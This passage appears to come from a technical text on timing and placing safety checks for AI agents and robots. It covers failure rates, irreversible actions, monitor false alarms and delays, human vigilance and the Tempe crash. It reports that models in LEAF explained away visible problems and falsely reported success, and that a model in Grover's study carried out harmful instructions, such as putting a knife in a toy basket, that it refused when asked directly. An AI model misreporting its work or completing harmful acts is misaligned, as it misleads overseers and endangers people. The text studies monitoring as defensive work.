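All these formulas need a value for the failure rate λ, and a new robot has little history from which to estimate it. Green and Bell divide the number of failures by the operating time if there have been more than ten failures, and use a statistical method if there have been fewer. In their example, 750 devices ran for ten years and had 14 dangerous failures. A warehouse that has just bought its first robot might have only two scanner failures in 100 hours of operation, so it would need the statistical method.

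Two failures in 100 hours suggest a rate of 0.02 per hour, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be anywhere from 0.0024 to 0.072. This puts the best interval for the scanner between 32 minutes and 2.9 hours. If the operator checks every hour, the total cost is 21% higher than necessary when the true rate is at the top of its range. When the rate is at the bottom, the cost is 61% higher, but the excess is only 43 cents an hour. A rough estimate of λ is therefore enough to start with when the loss is only money. An error in λ matters more when the estimate comes from a different kind of work, since a robot that moves from cardboard boxes to glass may start failing at a rate far outside the range.

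### Faults that come in clusters

The formulas also assume that one fault does not make another more likely. This is doubtful for AI agents, because an agent may base its next step on its last mistake. For example, a robot that puts a crate on the wrong shelf may then plan using a map of the warehouse that is no longer correct.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in one set of coding tasks, a software agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The paper cautions that part of this drop may occur because difficult tasks make both the earlier and the later failure more likely.

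In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether past errors help predict future ones. They used a Hawkes process, in which each error raises the rate of further errors and the effect fades with time. They compared it with a model that used the same background information but no error history.

One dataset came from coding agents working on five software projects. The models were fitted on earlier tasks and tested on 78 later sessions containing 52 errors. The Hawkes model predicted the timing of errors better, with a log-likelihood gain of 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), roughly equivalent to a 20% higher probability for each error. The other dataset covered 950 runs of 12 AI models on tasks with conflicting goals, and the gain there was about 15% per failure.

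The evidence is suggestive but limited, and none of the agents controlled a robot. Only 23 of the 52 errors in the coding test came after another error in the same session. On an earlier, smaller test set, the 95% interval for the gain included zero, and the researchers had explored the data before they chose the larger set. They also acknowledge that differences in task difficulty can produce clusters of errors even if one error does not cause another.

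The cause of a cluster of errors may not matter for scheduling checks, because an error is a reason to check more often whether it caused the next one or only shows that the task is hard. Suppose the robot's arm develops faults at 0.01 per hour 98% of the time and at 0.5 per hour during bad spells, which make up the remaining 2%. The average is still about 0.02 per hour, and checking every 8.5 minutes still costs about $14 an hour. Checking every 12 minutes in calm periods and every 1.7 minutes in bad spells lowers the cost to about $11 an hour and reduces dropped loads by a fifth.

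*Cadence* (2026) applies a simple version of this idea to coding agents, using a rule that needs no estimate of any failure rate. After each check that finds only minor problems, the interval grows by a fixed step, up to a maximum. After serious misbehaviour, the interval returns to its starting value.

Yan and colleagues also let the supervisor decide when to take over. In their model, a person can direct the work with AI assistance or leave it to the AI. The person's checking makes one error less likely to lead to another, but checking and handovers both cost money. They trained a program to make these decisions in a simulated project. It outperformed both permanent human control and permanent AI control, but it did worse without a memory of when errors had occurred.

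In simulations that started under AI control, the share of time under human control depended strongly on how much one error raised the risk of another. It was 0.9% when this effect was half its normal strength, 46% at normal strength and 74% at one and a half times normal strength. The fixed part of the cost of human control had a similarly large effect. Raising it from 75% to 125% of its normal level cut the human share from 76% to 14% and increased the chance of at least three errors in quick succession from 37% to 57%.

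The researchers built the benefit of supervision into the simulator, so these results do not show that real checks would break up a cluster. They also assumed that the supervisor learns of every error as it happens. A monitor that checks every 12 minutes may detect the first error up to 12 minutes late, and by then others may have followed, so the interval in calm periods must still be short enough to catch the start of a cluster.

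### Harm without an agreed price

At the cheapest interval for the loose arm, a load falls about once every 1,450 hours. That may be acceptable if the load is a box of tiles. If it could fall on a person, the operator might set F at $1 million, which cuts the cheapest interval by the formula to 51 seconds. A load would still fall about once every 14,000 hours, so a fleet of 20 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would drop nearly three a year.

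An alternative is to set a limit on the harm itself. *Inspection Policies* does this for a standby generator by finding the longest interval at which the probability that it has failed when the power goes out stays below a chosen value. For faults that give a warning, harm occurs at a rate of about λT/(2μ), so keeping it below r events per hour requires

T ≤ 2μr/λ.

If the operator accepts at most one dropped load per 100,000 hours, the arm needs a check every 7.2 s. Under such a limit, the interval is inversely proportional to the error rate instead of its square root, so an agent that makes twice as many mistakes needs twice as many checks. At $1 each, these checks would cost $500 an hour. The operator would do better to buy a cheaper monitor or fit a second bracket that holds the arm when the first one loosens.

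## Placing checks before actions that cannot be undone

A monitor that checks at set intervals has to catch a fault while it is still developing, and some harm happens too fast for that. If the warehouse robot opens its gripper while holding a crate 1 m above the floor, the crate lands 0.45 s later. The monitor can't stop the fall once it starts, so even a very short checking interval would not prevent the harm. Before the release, the monitor has time to check the floor below, because the robot can keep holding the crate until the check is done.

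Checking before every act would be slow, so the engineer first has to work out which acts need it.

### Degrees of reversibility

People can undo most actions with enough time, money and the right tools. Suppose a cleaning robot locks a door behind it. If it carries the key, it can unlock the door in two seconds. If the key is inside the room, a locksmith might need an hour and charge $150. If someone in the room needs an ambulance, an hour is too long, even though the locksmith could still open the door.

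*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) measures the cost of undoing an action. An action has a weak budget of k if, whatever its outcome, the agent could return to its previous state at a cost of at most k, given some luck. It has a strong budget of k if some plan guarantees that return at a cost of at most k. In the paper's example, a shopping agent can undo adding an item to its cart at a cost of 1. Undoing an order that has already shipped costs at least 12, because the agent has to return the item, find it again and put it back in the cart. The order has no strong budget, because the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it.

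One proposed rule is that an agent should ask a person before any action without an acceptable strong budget. For example, a robot that drops a bolt into a machine might get it out on the first try, but nobody can say how many tries it will take. Under this rule, the robot should ask before it carries loose bolts over the machine.

In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) instead estimate the probability that an agent returns to its earlier state within a fixed number of steps. Their program tries each action repeatedly and counts the returns. This works in the small simulated worlds they used, but a physical robot would have to repeat harmful actions, such as breaking vials, many times to learn that they can't be undone.

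Reversibility also depends on who is available to help. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) call an action irreversible if the robot cannot undo it with its own abilities. Their simulated lunar rover permanently damages a connector if it pulls a module out of a live power unit. An astronaut could replace the connector, but the rover can't. Similarly, a warehouse robot's mistake may be easy to fix during the day but irreversible at night, when nobody is there.

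Moving the robot back is often not enough to undo an action. Gao and colleagues describe a cap that slips while a robot is handling a vial. The arm can return to its earlier position, but the cap may have moved and its threads may be partly disengaged. The robot also has to detect that a repair is needed. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 40 simulated tasks with hidden traps. When a later movement undid a completed step, the models seldom restored all the lost progress. They often noticed that something looked wrong, but explained it away and reported success.

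For some acts, a check afterwards can do little more than record the harm:

| Act | What a check afterwards can still do | What to check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring | Stop the flow, but not separate liquids that have mixed | The contents of both containers and the amount |
| Cutting | Record that the piece is too short | The marked line and whatever lies behind the blade |
| Releasing a load | Record where it landed | The support below and anyone nearby |
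| Locking a door | Get it unlocked, if someone has the key | Who is inside and where the key is |

Pouring is a borderline case because it takes time. At 50 ml/s, a robot that is checked every 2 s and needs 0.5 s to tilt the bottle back can pour 125 ml into the wrong container. That hardly matters for water in a flowerpot, but bleach releases chlorine gas from the first splash into a bucket of acid cleaner.

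A check can go out of date before the robot acts. Suppose a robot is about to drop a crate, and a person is standing 2 m from where it will land. Walking at 1.6 m/s, the person would reach that spot in 1.25 s. The crate takes 0.45 s to fall, so the robot has to let go within 0.8 s of the observation. An employee who needs 5 s to confirm that this is the right shelf is too slow to rule out someone walking underneath. Slow checks should therefore come first, and a fast sensor should look for people last.

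### Choosing which steps to check

*When Should Users Check?* presents a model for placing checks within a sequence of steps. Each step has its own probability of success, and once one step goes wrong, every later result is wrong too. At each check, the user judges whether the latest result is right. If it isn't, the user goes through the steps since the last successful check to find the first mistake, tells the agent how to correct it, and waits while the agent redoes the work from there. Like the model for hidden failures, this one balances the effort of checking against the loss from finding a mistake late.

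Let V(i) be the shortest expected time to finish the task once the user knows that step i is correct. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time is

E(i, j) = c + P·V(j) + Σ qₘ[(m − i)d + rₘ + … + rⱼ + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. Here c is the time to confirm a result, d the time to inspect one step and rₘ the time to redo step m. P is the probability that all the steps up to j succeed, and qₘ is the probability that step m is the first to fail. The time to explain a correction is missing because every mistake needs one, wherever the checks are. V(i) is the smallest value of E(i, j), and a computer finds it by starting at the last step and working backwards. This method is called dynamic programming.

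The paper's example has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. When only step 5 is left, the user has to make one check. In 15% of cases the user also spends one unit on finding the mistake and one on redoing the step, and is then back at the same point:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), so V(4) = 1.53.

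With steps 4 and 5 left, checking after each step takes 3.06 units on average, while checking only after step 5 takes 2.39, so the program skips the check after step 4. Working back to the start, it places checks after steps 2 and 5, for an expected total of 7.5 units. Checking after every step would take 9.0 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.7. These totals exclude the agent's first run through the steps, which takes equally long under any schedule. The first two steps are the least reliable, and the check after step 2 keeps their mistakes from affecting the later steps.

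The researchers tested such schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task with the program's checks and with a single check at the end. The program's checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 s, or by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when it came late. In separate simulations, the program's schedules were also slightly faster than any number of randomly placed checks.

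### When one step cannot be redone

These were all tasks on a screen, and the agent could redo any step in 10 or 20 s. Suppose instead that step 4 of the example is the release of a crate, and redoing it costs R units because someone has to clean up and fetch another crate. The best schedule changes once R exceeds about 4.7:

| Checks after steps | Expected time if R = 1 | Expected time if R = 100 |
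|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.7 | 123.0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 9.0 | 26.4 |
| 2 and 5 | 7.5 | 36.0 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 7.8 | 25.3 |

The new schedule has a check directly before step 4, so the robot no longer releases a crate because of an undetected mistake in the first three steps. But step 4 itself fails 15% of the time, which means an average of 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.176 failures before it succeeds. Each failure adds R to the time, so at R = 100 these failures account for 17.6 of the 25.3 units of expected time. As R grows without limit, the expected time under every schedule does too, and the program can no longer rank them.

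No placement of checks removes this loss, because the model's checks cover only the results of completed steps. The check before step 4 should also cover the planned release position, the grip and the space below. If that caught enough mistakes to raise the step's success rate from 85% to 99%, the loss from that step's own failures would fall from 0.18R to 0.01R.

The model can also omit the most important check. In a simulated 16-step task, the number of checks fell as the agent became more reliable, and at 99% success per step only the check at the end remained. Under that schedule, a very reliable robot would release its crate before anyone checked. *When Should Users Check?* suggests studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For an action that nobody can undo, a mandatory check is safer than setting a very large penalty for redoing it, because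 somebody has to estimate that penalty.

### Checking only before irreversible acts

Huang and colleagues built a rule of this kind into their lunar rover, which repairs equipment and delivers cargo. An AI model plans the rover's actions, and a separate program approves or blocks each one. The program marks each of an action's preconditions as true, false or undecided, based on surveyed data and its own measurements, not on statements from the model or the inventory records. A reversible action may go ahead unless a precondition is marked false, but an irreversible one may go ahead only if all of its preconditions are marked true. If some of these are undecided, the rover first makes the measurements that settle them with the fewest resources.

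The only acts that count as irreversible are pulling a module out of a live power unit and handing over cargo, which locks in place at its destination. In 58 simulated runs, the model proposed such an act 19 times while a precondition was still undecided, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The program held back all 23, and the rover did nothing hazardous in any run. A looser rule let an act go ahead unless a precondition was known to be false. In 36 runs under that rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. In six of the eight, it released cargo onto an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover could not pick it up.

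Holding back a handover usually meant reading a serial plate once, which took 5.7 s. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run of the same mission. When the program required proof before every action, including reversible ones, the median run took 1.50 times as long as the fastest.

A check can still take a long time if it comes at the wrong point in a task. The rover can read a serial plate only with an empty gripper, and on one delivery it had already picked up the cargo when the program required a reading. Putting the cargo down, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes. It would have been better to read the plate before the pick-up. The rover can also request slow approvals early. A request to Earth takes about five minutes, and the rover does reversible work while it waits.

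The rule depends on accurate sensors. When 5% of the readings in a simpler simulation were wrong, 2 of 1,000 runs contained a hazardous act. The safety proof also assumes that nothing relevant changes between the last equipment reading and the act, and that only the rover moves the cargo. Neither is safe to assume in a warehouse full of people. Somebody also has to list the irreversible acts in advance, because the rover will carry out any unlisted act without first verifying its assumptions.

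Robot arms can use the same idea. The system in *Reasoning on Call* (2026) checks an object's identity and position just before the gripper closes on it or releases it. In *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), the planning model places its own checkpoints. For example, after lifting an object, the robot pauses and continues only once a new camera image shows the object still in the gripper. If the object slips at that point, it falls a few centimetres, but a little later it might fall off the table. However, a model that overlooks a hazard may not place a checkpoint before it.

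### The last moment for a rescue

Once an action is under way, the deadline for intervening depends on what the robot can still do to change the outcome. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured this deadline in *PREFAIL* for an arm that carries a loose object on a flat plate at top speed. They replayed a run in which the object fell off and triggered the emergency stop halfway to the fall. If the object stayed on the plate, they tried a later stop, and if it fell, an earlier one, halving the remaining range each time. For a fall after 2 s and a precision of 0.01 s, eight replays are enough. The method also works on a real robot, although someone has to reset the scene for every replay.

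This search assumes that if one stop comes too late, any later stop will too. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) avoided that assumption by testing moments throughout each failed run. They ran two VLA models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, through 1,562 simulated episodes, of which 262 failed. They saved the complete simulation state every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted from 10,083 of these states a total of 128,340 times, usually with small random disturbances to the arm's movements.

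In some restarts the robot continued directly. In others it first carried out a fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which it froze, lowered and released anything it was gripping, and drew back its arm before the model took over again. The recoverability horizon is the last saved state from which the available responses still have at least an even chance of completing the task in the time left. The researchers estimated this chance cautiously, so two successes in four restarts did not count as an even chance.

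OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on the harder set of tasks. Only 14 of these failures had any point from which continuing had an even chance of success. Adding the recovery manoeuvre raised the number to 34, and the other 32 had no such point under either response. The median horizon for continuing was step 44 of 220. In runs where the robot dropped an object, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so a monitor triggered by a drop will usually be too late.

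When the researchers weakened the same model by adding larger errors to its movements, continuing could recover 51 of 87 failures, but the manoeuvre could recover only 41. In 8 of 20 failures that they tested more closely, the manoeuvre's chance of success fell and then rose again. A search that keeps halving the range could miss the later rise.

CheckVLA uses a related limit, the time after which none of its tested repairs works, but Liu and colleagues tested those repairs for only one system. In *RESCUE*, each monitor raised its alarm after the horizon for continuing in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. Alarms at random moments also came too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, because the chance to recover often ended early in the run, so the monitors' late alarms do not prove that they were poor monitors.

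### When an alarm is worth acting on

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether it pays to act on an alarm by stopping the robot, resetting the scene and starting again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. On the harder tasks, OpenVLA-OFT had one failure for every 6.3 successes. Each failure lasted the full 220 steps, which cost 0.23, so a perfect monitor that stopped every failure at the very start would save 0.23 each time. A false alarm costs about 1.3, for the reset and a new attempt. The savings therefore cover false alarms in at most

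0.23/(6.3 × 1.3) = 2.8%

of the runs that would have succeeded. The exact limit depends on when the false alarms occur. For a perfect monitor it was 2.8–3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% with π0.5.

A real monitor has less room for error. One that raised an alarm when the arm had stopped moving for too long detected 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but on average only at step 133. Its break-even false-alarm rate was 1.0%, and its actual rate was 7.25%. On the harder tasks, the researchers found no monitor that was reliably cheaper than never intervening. Standard measures of accuracy and timing nevertheless favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons across all conditions. Using the recovery manoeuvre instead of a reset cut the extra cost to between a third and a thirteenth of what it had been, but that was still not enough to show a benefit. One monitor saved money in some tests with the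 weakened model, which failed more often.

These limits apply to work in which a failure wastes only time. Every failure in the study was a simulated robot running out of steps. Suppose each failure also did damage worth one reset, and a perfect monitor prevented it. The saving per failure would rise to 1.23 resets, and the loss per false alarm would rise to about 1.46, because the new attempt might also do damage. The limit on false alarms would then be 13% instead of 2.8%. With damage worth ten resets, it would be 56%. A monitor can therefore raise far more false alarms and still be worth using when the robot handles a glass vial than when it handles a wooden block, provided the alarms come before the vial breaks.

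### Asking before the first movement

An AI model that controls a robot may carry out an act that it can identify as harmful. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, put GPT-6 Astra in control of a small robot arm and gave it three harmful instructions, five times each: to put unlabelled vitamin tablets in the children's snack bowl, chocolate on the cat's platter and a knife in the toy basket. The control software repeatedly called the model for the next movement towards the user's goal. Its safety rules limited only the arm's speed and range, and it let the model abandon a goal only if the goal was unachievable.

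The model attempted all 15 instructions and completed four. The other 11 attempts failed because the arm could not manage the task. The model mentioned the harm in its recorded reasoning and notes in only 3 of 464 calls, each time at the start of a run, and then returned to planning the movement. In one of these calls, it noted that it had to consider safety and dosage before proceeding, but it never considered either.

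Grover then showed the same model the camera images from the start of each run and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and none of the 15 harmless ones, such as putting the knife on the cutting board. Asking takes one extra call to the model, and a "no" could stop the robot before it moves.

The test covered one model, one control program and one robot. With only 15 trials, the model's true refusal rate when asked could be as low as 80%. Each instruction named both the object and the place where a child or pet would find it, so the model did not have to discover the hazard from the images. Grover used recorded images instead of a running robot and did not test whether a safety reminder in the robot's ordinary instructions would work as well.

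Checking only at the start also misses anything that happens later. A robot may have good reason to carry a knife to the cutting board, but a child may put a hand on the board while the robot is on its way. The monitor should check again just before the gripper opens.

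## Allowing for slow and fallible monitors

The timing condition T + R < H assumes that the first check after a fault reveals it. Real monitors miss faults, raise false alarms and take time to produce a result, so the interval between checks has to allow for all three.

### Missed faults

Suppose each check by the warehouse robot's monitor has an 80% chance of detecting a pallet. If misses are independent, two checks both miss it 4% of the time, and three checks all miss it 0.8% of the time. Keeping misses below 1% therefore requires three checks before the intervention deadline, the last moment at which a response still prevents the harm. The third check can come as late as three intervals after the pallet comes into range, so at 1 m/s the longest allowable interval falls from 1.45 s to 0.48 s.

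If each check catches a fault with probability p, then k checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The engineer picks the smallest k that makes the probability of a miss low enough and replaces T with kT in the timing condition, as for a monitor that waits for several bad readings. A monitor that detects the pallet half the time needs seven checks, 0.21 s apart, while one that detects it 95% of the time needs two, 0.72 s apart.

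### Blind spots

A monitor's misses are often correlated. Two camera images taken 0.1 s apart are nearly identical, so a monitor that overlooks a glass bottle in the first will probably overlook it in the second.

Suppose the monitor's camera can never detect 5% of faults, but a single check still catches 80% of all faults. After three checks, the monitor has missed 5.4% of faults instead of 0.8%. After ten, it has still missed 5%, and checking more often cannot lower that figure. Adding a different kind of sensor would help more. If a laser scanner caught 80% of the faults that the camera can never detect, the remaining misses would fall to about 1%.

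An engineer can look for a blind spot by staging faults and counting how many the monitor misses twice in a row. If its misses were independent, it would miss 4% of the faults twice, or 12 out of 300. With the blind spot above, it would miss 7.4% twice, or about 22 out of 300.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, built a monitor that reads the internal activations of a robot's vision-language-action model, estimates how far the task has progressed and raises an alarm if progress falls behind schedule. Its score is the chance that it rates a random moment after a failure as riskier than a random normal moment, so guessing scores 0.5. The monitor scored 0.87 on stacking blocks but only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans without spilling any. They suggest that spilled beans take up so little of the image that the activations hardly change. However, the monitor scored 0.84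 on the beans when they trained it only on other tasks, so the activations may well contain the information and the fault may lie in the training. It is hard to be sure with 20 runs per task, but in either case, running the original monitor ten times as often would probably not reveal the spill.

### False alarms

Checking more often also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If it checks once a second and raises a false alarm on 1% of checks, it raises 36 an hour. If the robot stops at each alarm and an employee needs 30 seconds to clear it, the robot stands still for 18 minutes of every hour. For a fault that occurs once in 50 hours, the monitor would raise 1,800 false alarms for every real one.

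Even a low false-alarm rate per check adds up over a long run. At 1% per check, a run of 60 checks has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. In *RESCUE*, the break-even limit on the harder tasks was a false alarm in about 2.8% of good runs, which would require a rate below 0.05% per check over 60 checks.

The usual remedy is to wait for a second detection, but then more checks have to fit before the deadline. For a monitor that catches the pallet 80% of the time and raises a false alarm at 1% of checks, with all errors independent, the options are:

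| When the monitor stops the robot | Checks needed to miss under 1% | Longest interval (s) | False alarms per hour at that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one detection | 3 | 0.48 | 74 |
| After two detections in any five checks | 5 | 0.29 | 5 |
| After two detections in a row | 8 | 0.18 | 2 |

Requiring two detections in a row cuts false alarms by 97%, even though the monitor checks almost three times as often. The benefit shrinks if false alarms also come in clusters. For example, a patch of sunlight on the floor may cause false detections from the camera for a whole minute, and requiring a second detection then doesn't help.

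### How long a machine takes to decide

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that when safety measures add computing time, a correct verdict can come too late to matter. A slow verdict adds to R and may also limit T, because a computer that handles one image at a time cannot start the next check until it has finished the last.

*VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured these delays for a monitor that interrupts action chunks. Like CheckVLA's monitor, it compares camera images with a neural network's predictions. A check takes 27 ms on average, including 21 ms to convert the image into a form the network can use. The robot arm makes ten movements a second, so each check has to finish within 100 ms, and all 500 measured checks did. The monitor runs while the arm is moving, so the arm hardly ever waits for it.

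The robot takes much longer to react than the 27 ms needed for the check. The monitor interrupts only after five bad readings in a row. If a fault starts just after a reading, the first bad reading comes up to 100 ms later and the fifth another 400 ms after that. The VLA model then needs 243 ms to plan new movements. It may therefore take about 0.77 s from the fault to the first new movement, and the check accounts for less than 4% of that. A computer twice as fast would save 13 ms on the check, while acting on the third bad reading would save 200 ms. After each interruption, the monitor also waits ten steps, or one second on this arm, before it can interrupt again.

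In 180 trials with the real arm, the system raised the success rate from 55.6% to 73.3%. The gain was largest when someone moved the object or its target during the task, from 40% to 68.3%. But better timing may explain little of the improvement. In a simulated comparison with about the same number of model calls, replanning at fixed intervals succeeded in 61.3% of runs and replanning after an alarm in 62.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Success rose to 67.1% when the monitor's measurements also guided the new plan.

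Other monitors range from almost instant to slower than the robot they watch. Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe takes 0.026 ms. They compared it with Robometer, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, which takes 550 ms. After extra training on both successful and failed runs, Robometer was slightly better at telling the two apart, scoring 0.922 against the probe's 0.909 on the same scale as before. When both were set to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs, Robometer had detected 34% of failures by the halfway point, compared with 19% for the probe.

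On the warehouse robot, Robometer's delay would count twice. Even with checks run back to back, a pallet could appear just after one image is taken and be missed until the next, 0.55 s later. The verdict would then take another 0.55 s. The total of 1.1 s fits within the 1.45 s available at 1 m/s, but there would not be time for a second check. If Robometer needed three checks to be reliable enough, the total would be 2.2 s, and the robot would have to slow to about 0.7 m/s.

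The probe's speed is also slightly misleading, because the probe reads activations that the VLA model produces while planning and has nothing new to read until the model runs again. If the robot runs its model every 0.8 s, the probe checks every 0.8 s. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) included the model's running time when it timed several monitors with the VLA model π0.5. One run of the model took 67 ms, and a monitor that reads its activations took about the same in total. A separate detector that used only the camera image took 9.7 ms and did not need the model. The slowest monitor, which estimates how uncertain the model is about its movements, took 776 ms.

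A robot can use a fast monitor that stops it at the first sign of trouble and a slow one that decides whether it may continue. If the slow monitor takes 0.55 s to clear a false alarm, 36 false alarms an hour stop the robot for about 20 s instead of 18 minutes, plus the time to brake and restart. The slow monitor will sometimes clear a real alarm, so the total has to include its misses.

### How researchers score detection time

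Published detection times are hard to compare because researchers treat missed failures differently. Bhardwaj and colleagues average only over the failures that the monitor detects. Their probe raised its alarm 60% of the way through a run on average, but detected only 64% of failures. Liu and colleagues average over all failures and count a miss as an alarm at the end of the run. By that method, the probe's figure would be about 74%. The difference can be much larger. A monitor that catches one failure in ten, 20% of the way through the run, scores 20% by the first method and 92% by the second.

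Neither figure includes false alarms, so the *ReAP* study also uses a combined score called balanced time-weighted accuracy:

score = ½ × [(1 − detection time) + share of successful runs without an alarm].

Here detection time is measured as a fraction of the run, and a miss counts as 1. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that raises an alarm at the start of every run.

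Accounting for false alarms changes how some of the published results look. With the VLA model π0, a monitor called Diff-DAgger had an excellent detection time of 0.163 but a combined score of only 0.454, which is worse than having no monitor. By the formula, these numbers mean that only 7% of successful runs passed without a false alarm. ReAP had the best combined score in all four simulated comparisons, but the same calculation gives it false alarms in 27% of successful runs with one VLA model, OpenVLA, and 4.5% with π0, averaged over five alarm settings. Both rates are above the *RESCUE* break-even limit for work in which a failure wastes only time.

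All these scores measure time as a fraction of the run, but the engineer needs to know whether the alarm came before the intervention deadline. An alarm 60% of the way through a 20 s run comes at 12 s, which is too late if the vial broke at 10 s. The more useful figures are the share of faults that trigger an alarm before the deadline and the number of false alarms per hour.

### How often people look

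Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report for NASA, applied sampling theory to people who watch instruments. A person can look at only one instrument at a time. If a needle's movement contains no frequencies above W hertz, an ideal observer who wants to follow it has to look at least 2W times a second, as the sampling theorem requires. Each look takes

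K log₂(A/E) + C seconds,

where A is the typical size of the needle's swings, E is the error the observer can accept, K is the time needed to take in one bit of information and C covers moving the eyes and the shortest possible look. Multiplying this by 2W gives the share of the observer's time that the instrument takes up. Adding the shares for all the instruments gives the total workload, which cannot exceed 100%.

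Suppose an employee watches robots on several screens, and each screen needs a one-second look every 10 seconds. Each screen takes up 10% of the employee's time, so the employee can watch at most ten. If the screens need attention at random moments, problems start well below that limit. With only five screens, the employee is busy with one of the other four about 40% of the time when the fifth needs a look. Senders and colleagues treat the waiting screens as a queue and calculate the chance of missing something from how often the demands overlap.

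Most observers only want to know whether a needle has left its normal range, so they do not need to follow its every movement. In this case the model predicts that they will look again once the chance that the needle has crossed a limit becomes too high, which happens sooner after a reading close to the limit. A self-triggered monitor sets the interval between its checks in much the same way. The experiments strongly supported the simple theory of how often and how long people look, but the researchers advised caution with the more complex versions, which they had not tested.

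Their theory describes people working near their limit. They considered people with too little to do harder to analyse and less important for many practical purposes. Yet someone who watches a mostly reliable robot usually has too little to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies that link long use of automated systems to lower vigilance and a weaker ability to spot abnormal events. If an employee's chance of noticing a fault drops from 80% to 60% per look during a shift, it takes six looks instead of three to bring misses below 1%, at a time when paying attention has become harder.

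### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timings:

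| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected the pedestrian, but the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
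| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 s later.

The software detected the pedestrian early enough to stop, but each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and lost track of where she was heading. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. More frequent checks would probably have repeated the same mistakes.

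Uber had the software delay braking for one second because it was worried about false alarms. The pause gave the software time to confirm the danger and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. At 44 mph, the car needed about 21 m to stop with the hardest braking the road allowed. Without braking, it covered that distance in 1.1 s, so the intervention deadline was about 1.1 s before impact, even with brakes that took hold instantly. The pause began 0.1 s before that deadline and ended 0.9 s after it. By then, the software calculated that the braking it was permitted to use could no longer prevent the crash, and its design ruled out braking hard only to lessen the impact.

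According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The operator had about one second and used nearly all of it before she began to steer. Earlier in the trip, she had taken over 3 s after the car warned her that it was about to hand over control. If she needed 3 s again, even an alert at the start of the pause would have come too late. An alert at the first detection would have left her 2.6 s to brake, but a car that sounded an alert for every object it could not yet identify might sound alerts constantly.

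The operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down, once for 26.5 s straight. At 45 mph, the car would cover more than 500 m in that time. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, so this was more than a gradual loss of attention. She had also completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB said the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop properly monitoring a system that usually works. It also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly, although the company had the tools to supervise them.

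A second automatic monitor might have saved the pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off in self-driving mode because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system braked 1.4 s before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 variations and cutting the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a separate track test the same model of car either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

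### People who approve an agent's actions

Asking a person to approve each action avoids long, uneventful watches but creates other problems. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading requests closely after facing many in a row. People also tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and software agents can produce plans and results faster than anyone can review them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Their position paper takes much of its recent evidence from programmers who supervise coding agents, but a warehouse employee who has to approve every movement of a robot could easily stop checking closely too.

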